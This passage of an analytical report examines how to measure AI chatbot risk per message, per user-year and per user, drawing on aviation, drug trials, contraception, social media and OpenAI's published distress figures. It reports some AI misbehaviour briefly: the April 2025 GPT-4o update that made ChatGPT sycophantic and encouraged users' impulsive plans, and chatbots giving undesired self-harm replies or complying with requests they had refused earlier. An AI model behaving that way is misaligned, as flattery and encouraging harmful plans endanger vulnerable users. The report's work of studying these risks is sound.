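The problem gets worse when the groups within one trial have unequal follow-up. Suppose that 1,000 patients take a drug for two years on average, while 1,000 others take a placebo for only one year on average, because many give up when it doesn't help them. The drug group has 40 heart attacks and the placebo group has 20. The shares are 4% and 2%, so the drug seems to double the risk. But the drug group contributed 2,000 patient-years and the placebo group 1,000, so both had 2 heart attacks per 100 patient-years.

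Dividing by time works well if the danger is about the same in every month of treatment, but badly for an allergic reaction to the first dose. If 1% of patients react to that dose and everyone stays in the study, the rate is about 1 per 100 patient-years after one year and 0.25 after four, although the drug hasn't become any safer. The share of patients, or of first doses, is a better figure for that kind of event.

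Chatbot users also join and leave at different times. If a developer reports the share of users who had a given problem during a calendar year, a person who joined in December counts as much as one who joined in January. A fast-growing product will then look safer than it is. Reporting problems per user-year corrects this, but it doesn't show when the risk is highest in a user's first week.

### Contraception: one act and one year

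Contraceptive failure is usually reported per year. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 13% of women who rely on male condoms and 7% of those who rely on the pill have an unintended pregnancy in the first year of typical use. With perfect use, the figures are 2% and 0.3%. Typical use includes forgotten pills and sex without a condom, so its failure rate measures what happens to people who rely on a method, while the perfect-use rate is a better measure of the method itself.

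Yearly rates suit the choice of a contraceptive because most people choose a method for months or years. They also remove the need to count acts of sex, which couples rarely record and whose risk of pregnancy varies greatly over the menstrual cycle.

A single act is the right unit for emergency contraception because a woman takes it after one particular risk. Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2001 that one unprotected act on a random day leads to pregnancy about 3% of the time. In a trial that Glasier and colleagues published in 2010, 2.6% of women who took levonorgestrel within three days of sex became pregnant, compared with 1.8% of those who took ulipristal. Many of these women had sought help because the timing was risky, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the 3% for a random day. Nor can the 2.6% be compared with the condom's 13%, which covers a whole year of use rather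 than a single emergency.

Researchers also measure how often condoms break or slip per act. A break does not always lead to pregnancy, just as an undesired AI response does not always lead to injury, so couples want to know the pregnancy rate. But manufacturers can use the breakage rate to check whether a condom has improved long before enough couples have used it for a year to measure pregnancies.

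### Social media: views and people

Meta reports "prevalence", the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. Reviewers label a sample of views to estimate it. Counting views has an advantage over counting posts or removals, because a post that nobody saw did little damage, and the number of removals doesn't measure how much the company missed. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram.

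In the same year, Meta's own researchers asked Instagram users about their past seven days in a survey called BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. 28.3% said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram that week, and 8.1% said they had been bullied there. These figures became public in the lawsuit that more than 30 US states filed against Meta in October 2023. The states argued that Meta's prevalence figures had given the public a false impression of safety. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had worked on the survey, told a US Senate hearing the following month that the company should ask users about their experiences and publish the results.

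Meta replied that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things and that it acts on both. The first claim is correct. If bullying were spread evenly over all views at a prevalence of 0.055%, a user who saw about 600 pieces of content a week, fewer than 90 a day, would have a 28% chance of seeing some bullying that week. Both figures could therefore be accurate even if they counted exactly the same material.

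They don't, however, because users may call something bullying that the rules allow, or that a reviewer who doesn't know the people involved can't recognise. Prevalence also gives most weight to content that many people see. A cruel comment that only its target reads adds one view to the total, though it may matter more to that person than anything else on the site that week. Meta's reply also doesn't answer the states' main complaint, since the company regularly published one of the two figures and kept the other private.

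AI developers could run a similar survey. It would pick up replies that users found hurtful or frightening, but it would miss harms that users don't recognise, such as the confirmed delusions that Sharma and colleagues looked for.

### Three criteria for choosing a unit

The first criterion for choosing a unit is what drives the hazard. Aviation counts boardings because the danger comes with each take-off and landing, and drug trials count patient-years when the danger lasts as long as the treatment. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a poison can cause harm in one reply, so a rate per message is reasonable for that risk. Emotional dependence takes longer to develop, so a rate per message is a poor measure of it.

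The choice of unit also depends on what can be counted. Waymo rejects injured people per mile partly because federal crash reports list only the worst injury in each crash. AI developers can count messages far more easily than people or injuries, so the rate per message is tempting even where it is the wrong unit. In those cases, a small survey or a study of volunteers who agree to have their conversations linked may be more useful than a precise rate per message.

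Third, the choice of unit depends on the decision that the figure has to serve. An engineer comparing two versions of a model needs the rate of harm per 100,000 turns on the same traffic. A parent wants to know how likely a teenager is to come to harm over a year of use. A health ministry needs the yearly total of harms, including harms to people who never used the system. A regulator who sets a limit on tolerable risk has to say which of these measures the limit applies to. No single figure meets all these needs. The Department for Transport deals with this by publishing deaths and miles side by side, so that readers can work out other rates. An AI developer could do the same with events, messages, users and how long each person was a user.

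## How does a risk per interaction convert into a risk per user-year?

Multiplying the rate of events per message by the average number of messages per user-year gives the number of events per user-year. The share of users affected is harder to find, because it also depends on whether the events happen to many people or repeatedly to the same few.

### Events per user-year

The formula is

events per user-year = p × n

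where p is the per-interaction rate and n is the average number of interactions in a user-year. The total number of events is p times the total number of messages, and the total number of messages is n times the number of user-years, so dividing events by user-years leaves p × n.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 messages gets an undesired response (an invented rate). A person who sends 22.5 messages a week, about the ChatGPT average in 2025, sends 1,170 in a year. That gives 0.117 undesired responses per user-year, or about one for every 8.5 years of use. A group of 100,000 such users would get about 11,700 a year, and the total would be the same if a few hundred of them got them all.

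The formula holds for any amount of clustering, but only if p is the average over all *messages*. An average over users can give a different answer. Suppose that half the users send 340 messages a year and never get an undesired response, while the other half send 2,000 and get an undesired response to 2 in every 10,000 (these numbers are also invented). The average user sends 1,170 messages and the average of the two groups' rates is 1 in 10,000, so the formula gives 0.117 events per user-year again. The correct figure is 0.2, because the heavy users have 0.4 events a year each and the light users have none. The rate over all messages is 1.7 in 10,000, because most messages come from the heavy users, and with this rate the formula gives 0.2.

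A failure rate on test prompts has to be corrected for how common such prompts are before it can be used as p. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes such a correction and estimates that well-known jailbreak patterns appear in about 1% of the interactions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If a model failed on 5% of jailbreaks (an invented rate), p would be 5 in 10,000 and the average user would experience about 0.6 such failures a year, compared with 58 if the uncorrected 5% were used as p.

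There are also smaller ways to get n wrong. The figure of 1,170 applies only to someone who is active in all 52 weeks. A new user's first month doesn't show how much they will write later. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Chatterji and colleagues also count accounts, and browser cookies for people who don't log in. Someone with two accounts therefore looks like two lighter users, and the rate per account is lower than the rate per person.

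Williams and colleagues found 3.7 undesired responses about self-harm per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. At 1,170 turns a year, this would be 0.043 per user-year, or one for every 23 years of use. Among 800 million users, it would still be about 35 million undesired responses a year. The calculation assumes that the rate also applies to the kinds of users and conversations that Williams and colleagues left out. It does not estimate injuries or how many different people would receive these responses.

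### The share of users affected

If every interaction carries the same risk p, the chance of getting through one interaction without an event is 1 − p. If the interactions are also independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Everyone else meets at least one event:

share of users affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

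Epidemiologists use this formula to calculate how a small risk of HIV transmission per sexual contact adds up over many contacts. *Comparison of Self-Reported Sexual Activity Among Heterosexuals with Sexual Spread* derives it from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events in n independent tries.

With p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 1,170, a user has about an 11% chance of experiencing at least one event in a year. This is slightly below the 0.117 events per user-year because about 630 of the 100,000 users experience more than one event. The gap between the two figures widens as n grows. Over ten years at the same rate, the average user would experience 1.17 events, but 31% of users would experience none.

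For small risks, p × n therefore approximates the share of users affected, as long as the events are evenly spread. It is always an upper limit, because each event can add at most one person to the number affected. Under the assumptions above, at most 4.3% of users get an undesired response about self-harm from GPT-5.4 in a year, and the share may be far lower.

Real conversations violate both conditions behind the formula. Harmful replies are much more likely after some messages than others, and topic is only part of the reason. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. People who habitually use riskier wording will therefore have a higher p than others who ask for the same thing.

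Interactions are not independent when people repeat themselves. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation tool to flag hostile, sexual or manipulative messages from users. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier flagged one. Jailbreaks were the most repetitive, with 6,403 flags but only 2,199 different texts. A jailbreak that works once on a model will probably work on it again, so ten attempts with the same text are not ten independent tries. An earlier exchange can also change the user, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses.

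### What clustering changes

The table below shows three ways to distribute the same 11,700 hypothetical events among 100,000 users. Each user sends 1,170 messages a year, and users outside the at-risk group experience no events.

| Who carries the risk | Rate for them | Events in a year | Users affected | Events per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 11,700 | 11,040 (11%) | 1.06 |
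| 10% of users | 1 in 1,000 | 11,700 | 6,900 (6.9%) | 1.7 |
| 1% of users | 1 in 100 | 11,700 | 1,000 (1%) | 11.7 |

In the last row, nearly all of the 1,000 people at risk experience events, about one a month each. The rate per message and the number of events per user-year are the same in every row, so you can't tell from either figure which row describes a real product.

Clustering lowers the number of people affected because more of the events happen to people who have already had one. The total number of events stays the same, so the average number per affected user rises. That average equals the average number of events per user, p × n, divided by the share of users affected.

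When the risk differs between users, the formula becomes

share of users affected = average over all users of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ]

where pᵢ is the rate for user i and nᵢ is the number of interactions that user has. If the risk also varies from message to message, (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ becomes a product with one factor for each message: (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. This version still assumes that, once each message's own risk is known, the outcomes are independent.

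*The Meaning of Adherence When Behavioral Risk Patterns Vary* (de Bruin and Viechtbauer, 2012) gives an example of the effect from HIV research. It models women who each have 400 unprotected contacts in a region where 20% of men carry the virus. A woman's risk of infection is 14% if all 400 contacts are with one partner, and 21% if she has 40 contacts with each of ten partners. The average number of contacts with an infected man is 80 in both cases. But with one partner, a fifth of the women have all 400 contacts with an infected man and the rest face no risk, whereas with ten partners, 89% have at least one infected partner.

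Moderate differences between people matter much less. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* estimated the weekly risk of catching trachoma, an eye infection, for 1,410 people in two villages. The estimates ranged from 0.31% to 2.8%, with an average of 0.98%. Over 25 weeks, the average risk was 22%, the same figure the simple formula gives when everyone's weekly risk is set to 0.98%. The formula was badly wrong for individuals, whose risks over that period ranged from 8.5% to 42%. A developer could therefore use the simple formula for a whole population if the riskiest users had only a few times the average risk. The formula is inaccurate when most users have almost no risk and a few have a hundred times the average, as in the last row of the table.

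Large differences also make it unsafe to extrapolate from a short study to a longer period. *The Rise and Fall of HIV in High-Prevalence Countries* (Nagelkerke, Arora and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 563 heterosexual partners of people with HIV. Among those with fewer than ten unprotected contacts, 10% had caught the virus. After 2,000 contacts, only 23% had. A constant risk per contact high enough to infect 10% of people within ten contacts would infect practically everyone within 2,000.

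One explanation is that the most susceptible people catch the virus early, so those still uninfected after hundreds of contacts are mostly people at low risk. The risk then seems to fall with every contact even if nobody's own risk changes. Nagelkerke and colleagues also consider acquired immunity and a more infectious early stage of the disease, and say it is unclear how to interpret the pattern.

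The same thing would happen with a chatbot whose undesired responses all went to 1% of users. If 1 in 100 of the responses to those users were undesired, about 0.6% of all users would receive one in the first four weeks. Multiplying by 13 would predict 7.7% for the year, but the actual figure would be 1%.

### A test on OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's October 2025 figures can be used to check the assumption that risk is spread evenly, at least for distress that users show in their messages. If each message had the same independent chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, the share of messages with such signs and the number of messages per user would determine the share of weekly users with at least one such message.

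Users send an average of about 22 to 26 messages a week. Dividing the 18 billion weekly messages of July 2025 by that month's 700 million users gives 25.7, and dividing them by October's 800 million gives 22.5. The lower figure is probably too low, since it is correct only if traffic didn't grow between July and October.

| Signs in users' messages | Share of messages | Weekly users expected from an even spread | Lowest expectation after allowing for rounding | Weekly users reported |
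|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.22–0.26% | 0.11% | 0.07% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 0.67–0.77% | 0.56% | 0.15% |

If the flagged messages were spread evenly across users, more than three times as many people would show signs of psychosis or mania in their messages as OpenAI reported. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because even 0.005% of messages, the bottom of the rounding range, would give 0.11% of users, while the reported 0.07% could be at most 0.075% before rounding. The figures for emotional attachment are better evidence, because 0.03% leaves less room for rounding and the gap is larger. OpenAI's two percentages on suicide can't be used as a third test, because they count different things.

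Differences in how much people write are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Usage can be very uneven. In *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 18 of the 214 students who used a course chatbot sent more than half of the messages. But if ChatGPT's traffic were divided in the same way and every message still had a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, the expected share of weekly users with at least one such message would fall only from 0.225% to 0.224%. Even the heavy users would send only about 134 messages a week, too few for many of them to have two such messages by chance. For volume alone to bring the share down to 0.07%, most messages would have to come from people who each sent something like 30,000 a week, or one every 20 seconds day and night.

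People whose messages showed signs of psychosis or mania sent 3 to 4 such messages on average that week. If these messages were spread evenly among users, the average would be barely more than one. The risk per message must therefore differ greatly between users, or such messages must come in runs, or both. About one in seven of these people's messages showed such signs if they wrote as much as the average user, or one in 70 if they wrote ten times as much.

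Two things could distort the test. First, OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the share of users from the messages. If a single ambiguous message wasn't enough to count someone, the reported share would be too low for this comparison, and the method would account for part of the gap. Second, false alarms probably have the opposite effect. If they are spread more or less randomly across ordinary users, the genuine signs are even more concentrated than the figures suggest.

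Other research on ChatGPT also found strong clustering. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode. These cues included a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For most cues, most users almost never triggered the classifier, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users triggered it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. These cues are not harms, and heavy users of voice mode are not typical, so the exact distribution doesn't carry over to psychosis or to undesired responses.

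Anthropic's evidence is weaker on this point. In its summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic says that the worrying patterns most often involve users who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on emotionally charged decisions. But the study examined only single transcripts, so it can't show whether the same person came back the next day.

We also can't tell from OpenAI's figure of 3 to 4 messages a week whether anyone came back. Those messages could all come from one bad evening or be spread over several days. Even if they all came from one evening, the person might never appear in the count again, or might appear every week of the year.

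### From a weekly share to a yearly share

OpenAI reports that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the same people use the system every week of the year, the yearly share is at least 0.07%, if the same users show signs every week, and at most about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different users do each week. For 800 million users, that is between 560,000 and about 29 million people. If every user were equally likely to show signs each week, regardless of earlier weeks, the yearly share would also be about 3.6%, because few people would show signs in more than one week.

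Between the limits, Rothman's relation between prevalence, incidence and duration gives the answer. Call the weekly share w, and let D be the average number of weeks in a row in which a person shows signs. When conditions are stable, a fraction w/D of users start an episode each week. If nobody has more than one episode, the yearly share is everyone who shows signs in the first week plus those who start in the other 51:

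yearly share = w × (1 + 51/D)

If w = 0.07%, the yearly share would be about 1.0% for episodes lasting 4 weeks and about 0.34% for episodes lasting 13 weeks. The share is lower if some people have several separate episodes.

The little evidence on persistence suggests the lower part of the range. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users for up to three months. For those with at least 14 days of use, they fitted trend lines to the share of conversations with each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's use became more emotional. People who often show these cues therefore tend to go on showing them. Emotional attachment to a chatbot plausibly persists too, because it is more of a habit than a crisis. Persistence is less certain for psychosis or mania, because someone in a severe episode might stop using ChatGPT, go to hospital or recover.

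Real users also join and leave, which can bring the yearly share below the lower limit. Suppose the same 560,000 people show signs every week, but enough others come and go that 1.6 billion different people use the system during the year. The yearly share is then 0.035%, half the weekly share. The rate per user-year would be different, because people who stayed for only a few weeks would add little to the total number of user-years.

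Studies that need a monthly or yearly figure must make an assumption about repetition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) scales up one of OpenAI's weekly figures of 0.15% to estimate the number of relevant conversations per month. It acknowledges that the estimate could be too low because one user may have several such conversations, or too high because a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once. These errors may not cancel out. The share of *people* who have such conversations in a month of 4.3 weeks would be between 0.15%, if the same people had them every week, and about 0.65%, if different people did.

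A daily count of conversations also doesn't show how many people had them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 76,000 conversations a day have severe reality distortion potential, which adds up to about 28 million a year. These could come from 28 million people who each had one, or from 76,000 people who had one every day.

### The data that would settle it

A developer could answer the question with a table showing how many users experienced no events in a year, one event, two to five events, and so on. Readers could then calculate the share of users affected and the number of events per affected user. The table should also show how long each person was a user.

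An easier option is to follow one group of users and report the share with at least one event after 1, 4, 13 and 52 weeks. If the share hardly grows after the first week, the same people keep having events, whereas if it grows almost in proportion to time, most of the people affected each week are new. Just reporting the fraction of users with signs of psychosis or mania this week who also had them last week would considerably narrow the 0.07% to 3.6% range for the yearly share. If half of them did and nobody had a second episode, the average episode would last two weeks and the yearly share would be about 1.9%.

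Calculating these figures requires records that link a person's messages over months, which OpenAI already has. To study how usage changes after people sign up, OpenAI followed a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026 and sorted their messages into 53 categories. A 0.1% sample of 800 million weekly users would include about 560 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, enough to estimate how many of them return. But OpenAI left out users under 18 and banned accounts, and a study of harm should include both.

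This kind of data needs careful handling to protect privacy, but the calculation is still possible. Phang and colleagues linked classifier results to internal user identifiers without anyone reading the conversations, and stored only the category labels for the study. The published table would contain only totals. OpenAI already updates a public data page, *Signals individual data* (2026), with breakdowns of ChatGPT messages by topic, region and age group, and a table of events per user would fit there.

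## How does exposure to AI differ from exposure to other hazards?

Turning a rate per message into a yearly risk requires knowing how many messages people send in a year. OpenAI publishes totals, averages and growth rates for ChatGPT, but not how many people use it lightly and how many use it heavily.

### What OpenAI publishes about use

*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (IT之家, 2026) lists the weekly user numbers OpenAI has announced for ChatGPT: 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. Google and Meta each claim about a billion users or more, but they count monthly users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Someone who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but in only about one in four weekly totals. The same number of harms therefore gives a lower rate per monthly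 user than per weekly user.

The average of 22 to 26 messages per user per week dates from 2025, and the 26 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Signals data page doesn't give a newer one. The page shows which topics people write about and ranks countries by messages per person. The documentation for the first release of Signals describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month and lists only two kinds of figure, shares of messages and ranks. Anthropic's usage reports also contain only summary statistics.

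OpenAI could publish how much usage varies from person to person. The data that Chatterji and colleagues used include the number of messages each user sent each day since ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI already adds random noise to its Signals figures so that nobody can learn much about any single message, and it could add noise to a table of light and heavy users to protect individuals.

OpenAI reports that users sent 50% more messages over 28 days six months after sign-up than in their first 28 days. If use grew steadily by half over six months and then stayed level, a user would send over a third more messages in a year than the first month's rate would suggest. The six-month figure depends on less than seven weeks of sign-ups, because the data covered only accounts created on or after 15 October 2025 and ended on 31 May 2026.

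OpenAI excluded people who sent no messages in their first 28 days, but it doesn't explain how it treated those who quit later. Suppose four new users write equally often, then two double their messages and the other two quit. Average use stays the same if the two who quit are still counted, but doubles if they are left out.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and found that their habits hardly changed. Messages per conversation rose about 1.5 times across all users, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, since the products and years differ. A monthly message count also rises when someone opens the app on more days.

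### Light users, heavy users and long conversations

The best public evidence on how much use varies between people comes from *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), for which 1,252 people were paid to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The mean number of conversations per donor was 162, the median was 60, and the middle half of donors ranged from 15 to 193. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone at the top of that middle half would have had about 13 times as many chances of harm as someone at the bottom. These donors do paid online tasks, and two thirds of them are men, so the figures may not fit other users. The histories also cover different lengths of time, up to three years, which accounts for some of the variation.

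Copilot users also varied widely. Most were active on few days, while a small number were active on very many. Users who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each, so the differences multiply. For example, someone who uses a chatbot on five times as many days, with 1.5 times as many conversations per day and 1.2 times as many messages in each, sends nine times as many messages (these numbers are invented too).

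Most conversations are probably short. Hicke and Tomlinson's random sample of Copilot conversations averaged 4.6 messages, counting both sides, or little more than two exchanges. ChatGPT conversations may be longer, because Copilot was part of a search engine and about half or more of its tasks were simple lookups. But the suicides reported in the news often followed thousands of messages. Message counts don't measure time at the screen, since a user can reopen a ChatGPT conversation weeks later, and OpenAI publishes no distribution of session lengths.

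Researchers who lack company data often use WildChat, a collection of conversations. The estimate that about 1% of interactions contain well-known jailbreak patterns is based on it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat has far too many heavy users and automated requests to represent ordinary use, so the 1% estimate may be wrong for a mass-market chatbot.

### Teenagers and companion apps

The first release of Signals, like the growth figure, leaves out minors. Yet most of the prominent suicide cases in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues. They cite an April–May 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, systems designed for conversations that feel personal, and 12% used them for emotional support. The largest companion service, Character.AI,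 grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

In another survey they cite, from October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 reported using AI for mental health support at least once a week. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. Both figures may be right, because many people can each send a few such messages among many others, and the survey let respondents decide what counted as support. Surveys like these measure how many people are exposed, but not how much exposure each person has.

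### No prescribed dose

People can keep using a chatbot until they run out of time or reach the limit of their plan, whereas a medicine comes with a dose, and people travel for about an hour a day whatever vehicle they use.

Smoking, like AI use, has no prescribed dose, but exposure can still be measured. Epidemiologists record smoking in pack-years, one pack-year being 20 cigarettes a day for a year, and compare people at different levels. AI developers could likewise report risk separately for light and heavy users. But a count of interactions measures exposure less well than a count of cigarettes, because interactions vary more in risk. A thousand requests for recipes, for example, may be less risky than one conversation about suicide.

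### Heavy users are different people

People in distress may write to a chatbot more than others do. If so, heavy users will have more problems than light users even if the chatbot causes none of them. Drug researchers face the same difficulty with reliever inhalers. Patients with severe asthma use them more often, so heavy use is associated with a higher risk of death whether or not the inhalers increase that risk.

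Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest that the same caution applies to AI. People who later became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, so the amount of use cannot explain all the differences between heavy and light users.

Heavy users can also have a lower risk per use. People who drive few miles a year tend to have more crashes per mile than people who drive many, partly because they do more of their driving in towns. Copilot's heaviest users were more likely to use it for professional and creative tasks, so their average message may have been safer than a light user's. On a companion app, the opposite could be true. Reports therefore shouldn't multiply a rate measured on one product by the message counts of another.

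### One update reaches everyone

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A month earlier, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later said it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release.

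A single update can also make a product safer. The update of 3 October 2025 cut undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. But on OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable replies about extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of false answers to factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. These differences are small and might be due to chance, but they show why an update needs checking for more than the problem it is meant to fix.

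AI differs from other products mainly in how fast both faults and repairs can spread. Other products can also fail many people at once, as when a factory contaminates a batch of medicine or fits faulty airbags to millions of cars. But a car recall takes months or years and never reaches every owner, while OpenAI could replace its model within days.

Shared changes like these make the yearly total harder to predict from the average risk. Suppose each of 800 million users has a yearly risk of one in a million, independent of everyone else's (all numbers here are invented). The total would then be between about 745 and 855 harms in most years. Now suppose that in one year out of ten a bad update raises everyone's risk to 5.5 in a million, and in the other nine it is 0.5 in a million. There would be about 400 harms in a normal year and 4,400 in a bad one, but the average risk would still be one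 in a million, so a regulator who saw only the average couldn't distinguish this case from the first.

### Use and product change within a year

ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025. During that time, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model and then updated GPT-5. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the share of conversations in which users mainly express themselves also grew, from a few percent to about a fifth or more over three years. An average rate for 2025 therefore combines several models and a changing group of users, and it gives more weight to the later months because ChatGPT had more users by then.

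During the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus and people's contact with it also changed within months, so epidemiologists reported rates for each variant and for short periods. AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they know which model produced each reply and can report a separate rate for each version.

### People who never used the system

Someone who loses money to a scammer with a cloned voice may never have used an AI product. Tobacco is again a precedent, since passive smoking harms people who don't smoke. Researchers can study passive smoking by asking non-smokers whether they live or work with smokers.

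The exposure of such victims is often harder to measure for AI. For voice-clone fraud, the relevant number is how many people scammers call, but scammers don't report their calls, and failed attempts usually leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend in this fraud only by counting a broad population as exposed, rather than the people scammers had targeted. They suggest combining census data with surveys that ask people whether they have encountered such scams. They reached no classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

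### Telling a more dangerous system from a more used one

When the number of harms rises, the system may have become more dangerous, or more people may be using it, or journalists may be reporting more cases. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate the first two. They begin with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" An analyst then estimates the events and the exposure for two periods and compares how fast each has grown:

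change in events = change in exposure × change in the rate of events per exposure

A trend is "escalating" if exposure and the rate both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises while the rate falls, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but the rate rises, and "receding" if both fall. Under this method, the analyst should abstain if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

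The paper's main example is about conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the AI encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The paper calls this event "harm", but it is an undesired response by the AI.

Incident databases were of little use for the count. A language model found two matching reports in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the instances of harm they described rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two broad reports, one of them about OpenAI's own statistics on suicidal users. The OECD's incident monitor gave 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles.

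They therefore built an estimate from other figures:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and counted one conversation for each. The yearly totals were about 4 million exposed conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
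3. From OpenAI's published test results, they assumed that 60% of these conversations got an undesired response until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million undesired conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Between 2024 and 2025, exposure tripled while the rate of undesired conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the number of undesired conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7. At the 2024 rate, 7.2 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025 would have been undesired. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating and stress that a trend can be mitigating even when the total grows.

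### Does the trend survive if the levels are wrong?

The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are almost certainly wrong, so neither can be used as a count of bad conversations. OpenAI deliberately used hard test conversations, so the true share of undesired responses is probably far below 60%. Other errors make the figures too low, because counting one conversation per user misses repeat conversations, and the 0.15% leaves out some people who seek support over suicidal thoughts.

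A trend can be right even if the yearly totals are wrong. If the tests overstate the true failure rate tenfold in both years, both totals are ten times too high but their ratio is correct. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this kind of cancellation, but it works only if the factor is the same in both years. Williams and colleagues found no fixed ratio between failures on hard prompts and failures in production, though the relation was steadier for self-harm than for some other topics.

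OpenAI's estimate that the October update reduced the rate in real traffic by 65% gives some independent support to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But the assumed improvement over GPT-4o, from 60% to 8%, looks too large. That is a cut of 87%, while clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the rate had fallen by 52% in October and not at all before then, the average for 2025 would be about a fifth lower than for 2024, instead of 44% lower.

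The rise in the total is fairly robust to errors in the failure rates. On the same inputs, more than 3 million of the 4 million undesired conversations in 2025 took place before August, while the assumed rate was still the same as in 2024. Even with no undesired conversations after July, 2025 would have had more of them than 2024, which had 2.4 million.

The assumption that the 0.15% share applied in both years is weaker, because OpenAI published the figure only in October 2025. Under that assumption, exposed conversations tripled only because estimated users tripled. If the share in 2024 had been above 0.25%, the total number of undesired conversations would have fallen between the two years. The estimated fall in the rate would not change, because dividing undesired conversations by exposed ones cancels out the share of users.

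Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. The same method applied to single weeks gives the following picture, with the July row interpolated:

| Month | American weekly users, all chatbots | Exposed conversations a week | Assumed undesired share | Undesired conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | about 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | about 140,000 |
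| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

The weekly number rose to a large peak, then fell back to about where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period. It would also miss a brief episode such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

They give their classification a probability of 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". These probabilities assume that errors in exposure and in undesired conversations are independent. But they calculated the number of undesired conversations from exposure, so an overestimate of users inflates both and leaves the rate unchanged. For this source of error, assuming independence makes the trend in the rate look less certain than it is.

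However, it doesn't account for applying ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. If the other chatbots had a third of the traffic in 2025 and their rate of undesired responses stayed at 60% all year, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 42% instead of 33%, and the total would be about 5 million.

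## Which harms build up over many interactions?

A single reply that gives the wrong drug dose can hurt someone. Other harms depend on earlier exchanges. A chatbot may comply with a request that it refused an hour earlier, and a user may come to rely too heavily on the chatbot over several weeks, even if every reply was acceptable. Each of these patterns needs its own unit for reporting risk.

| How the harm arises | Example | Unit that suits it |
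|---|---|---|
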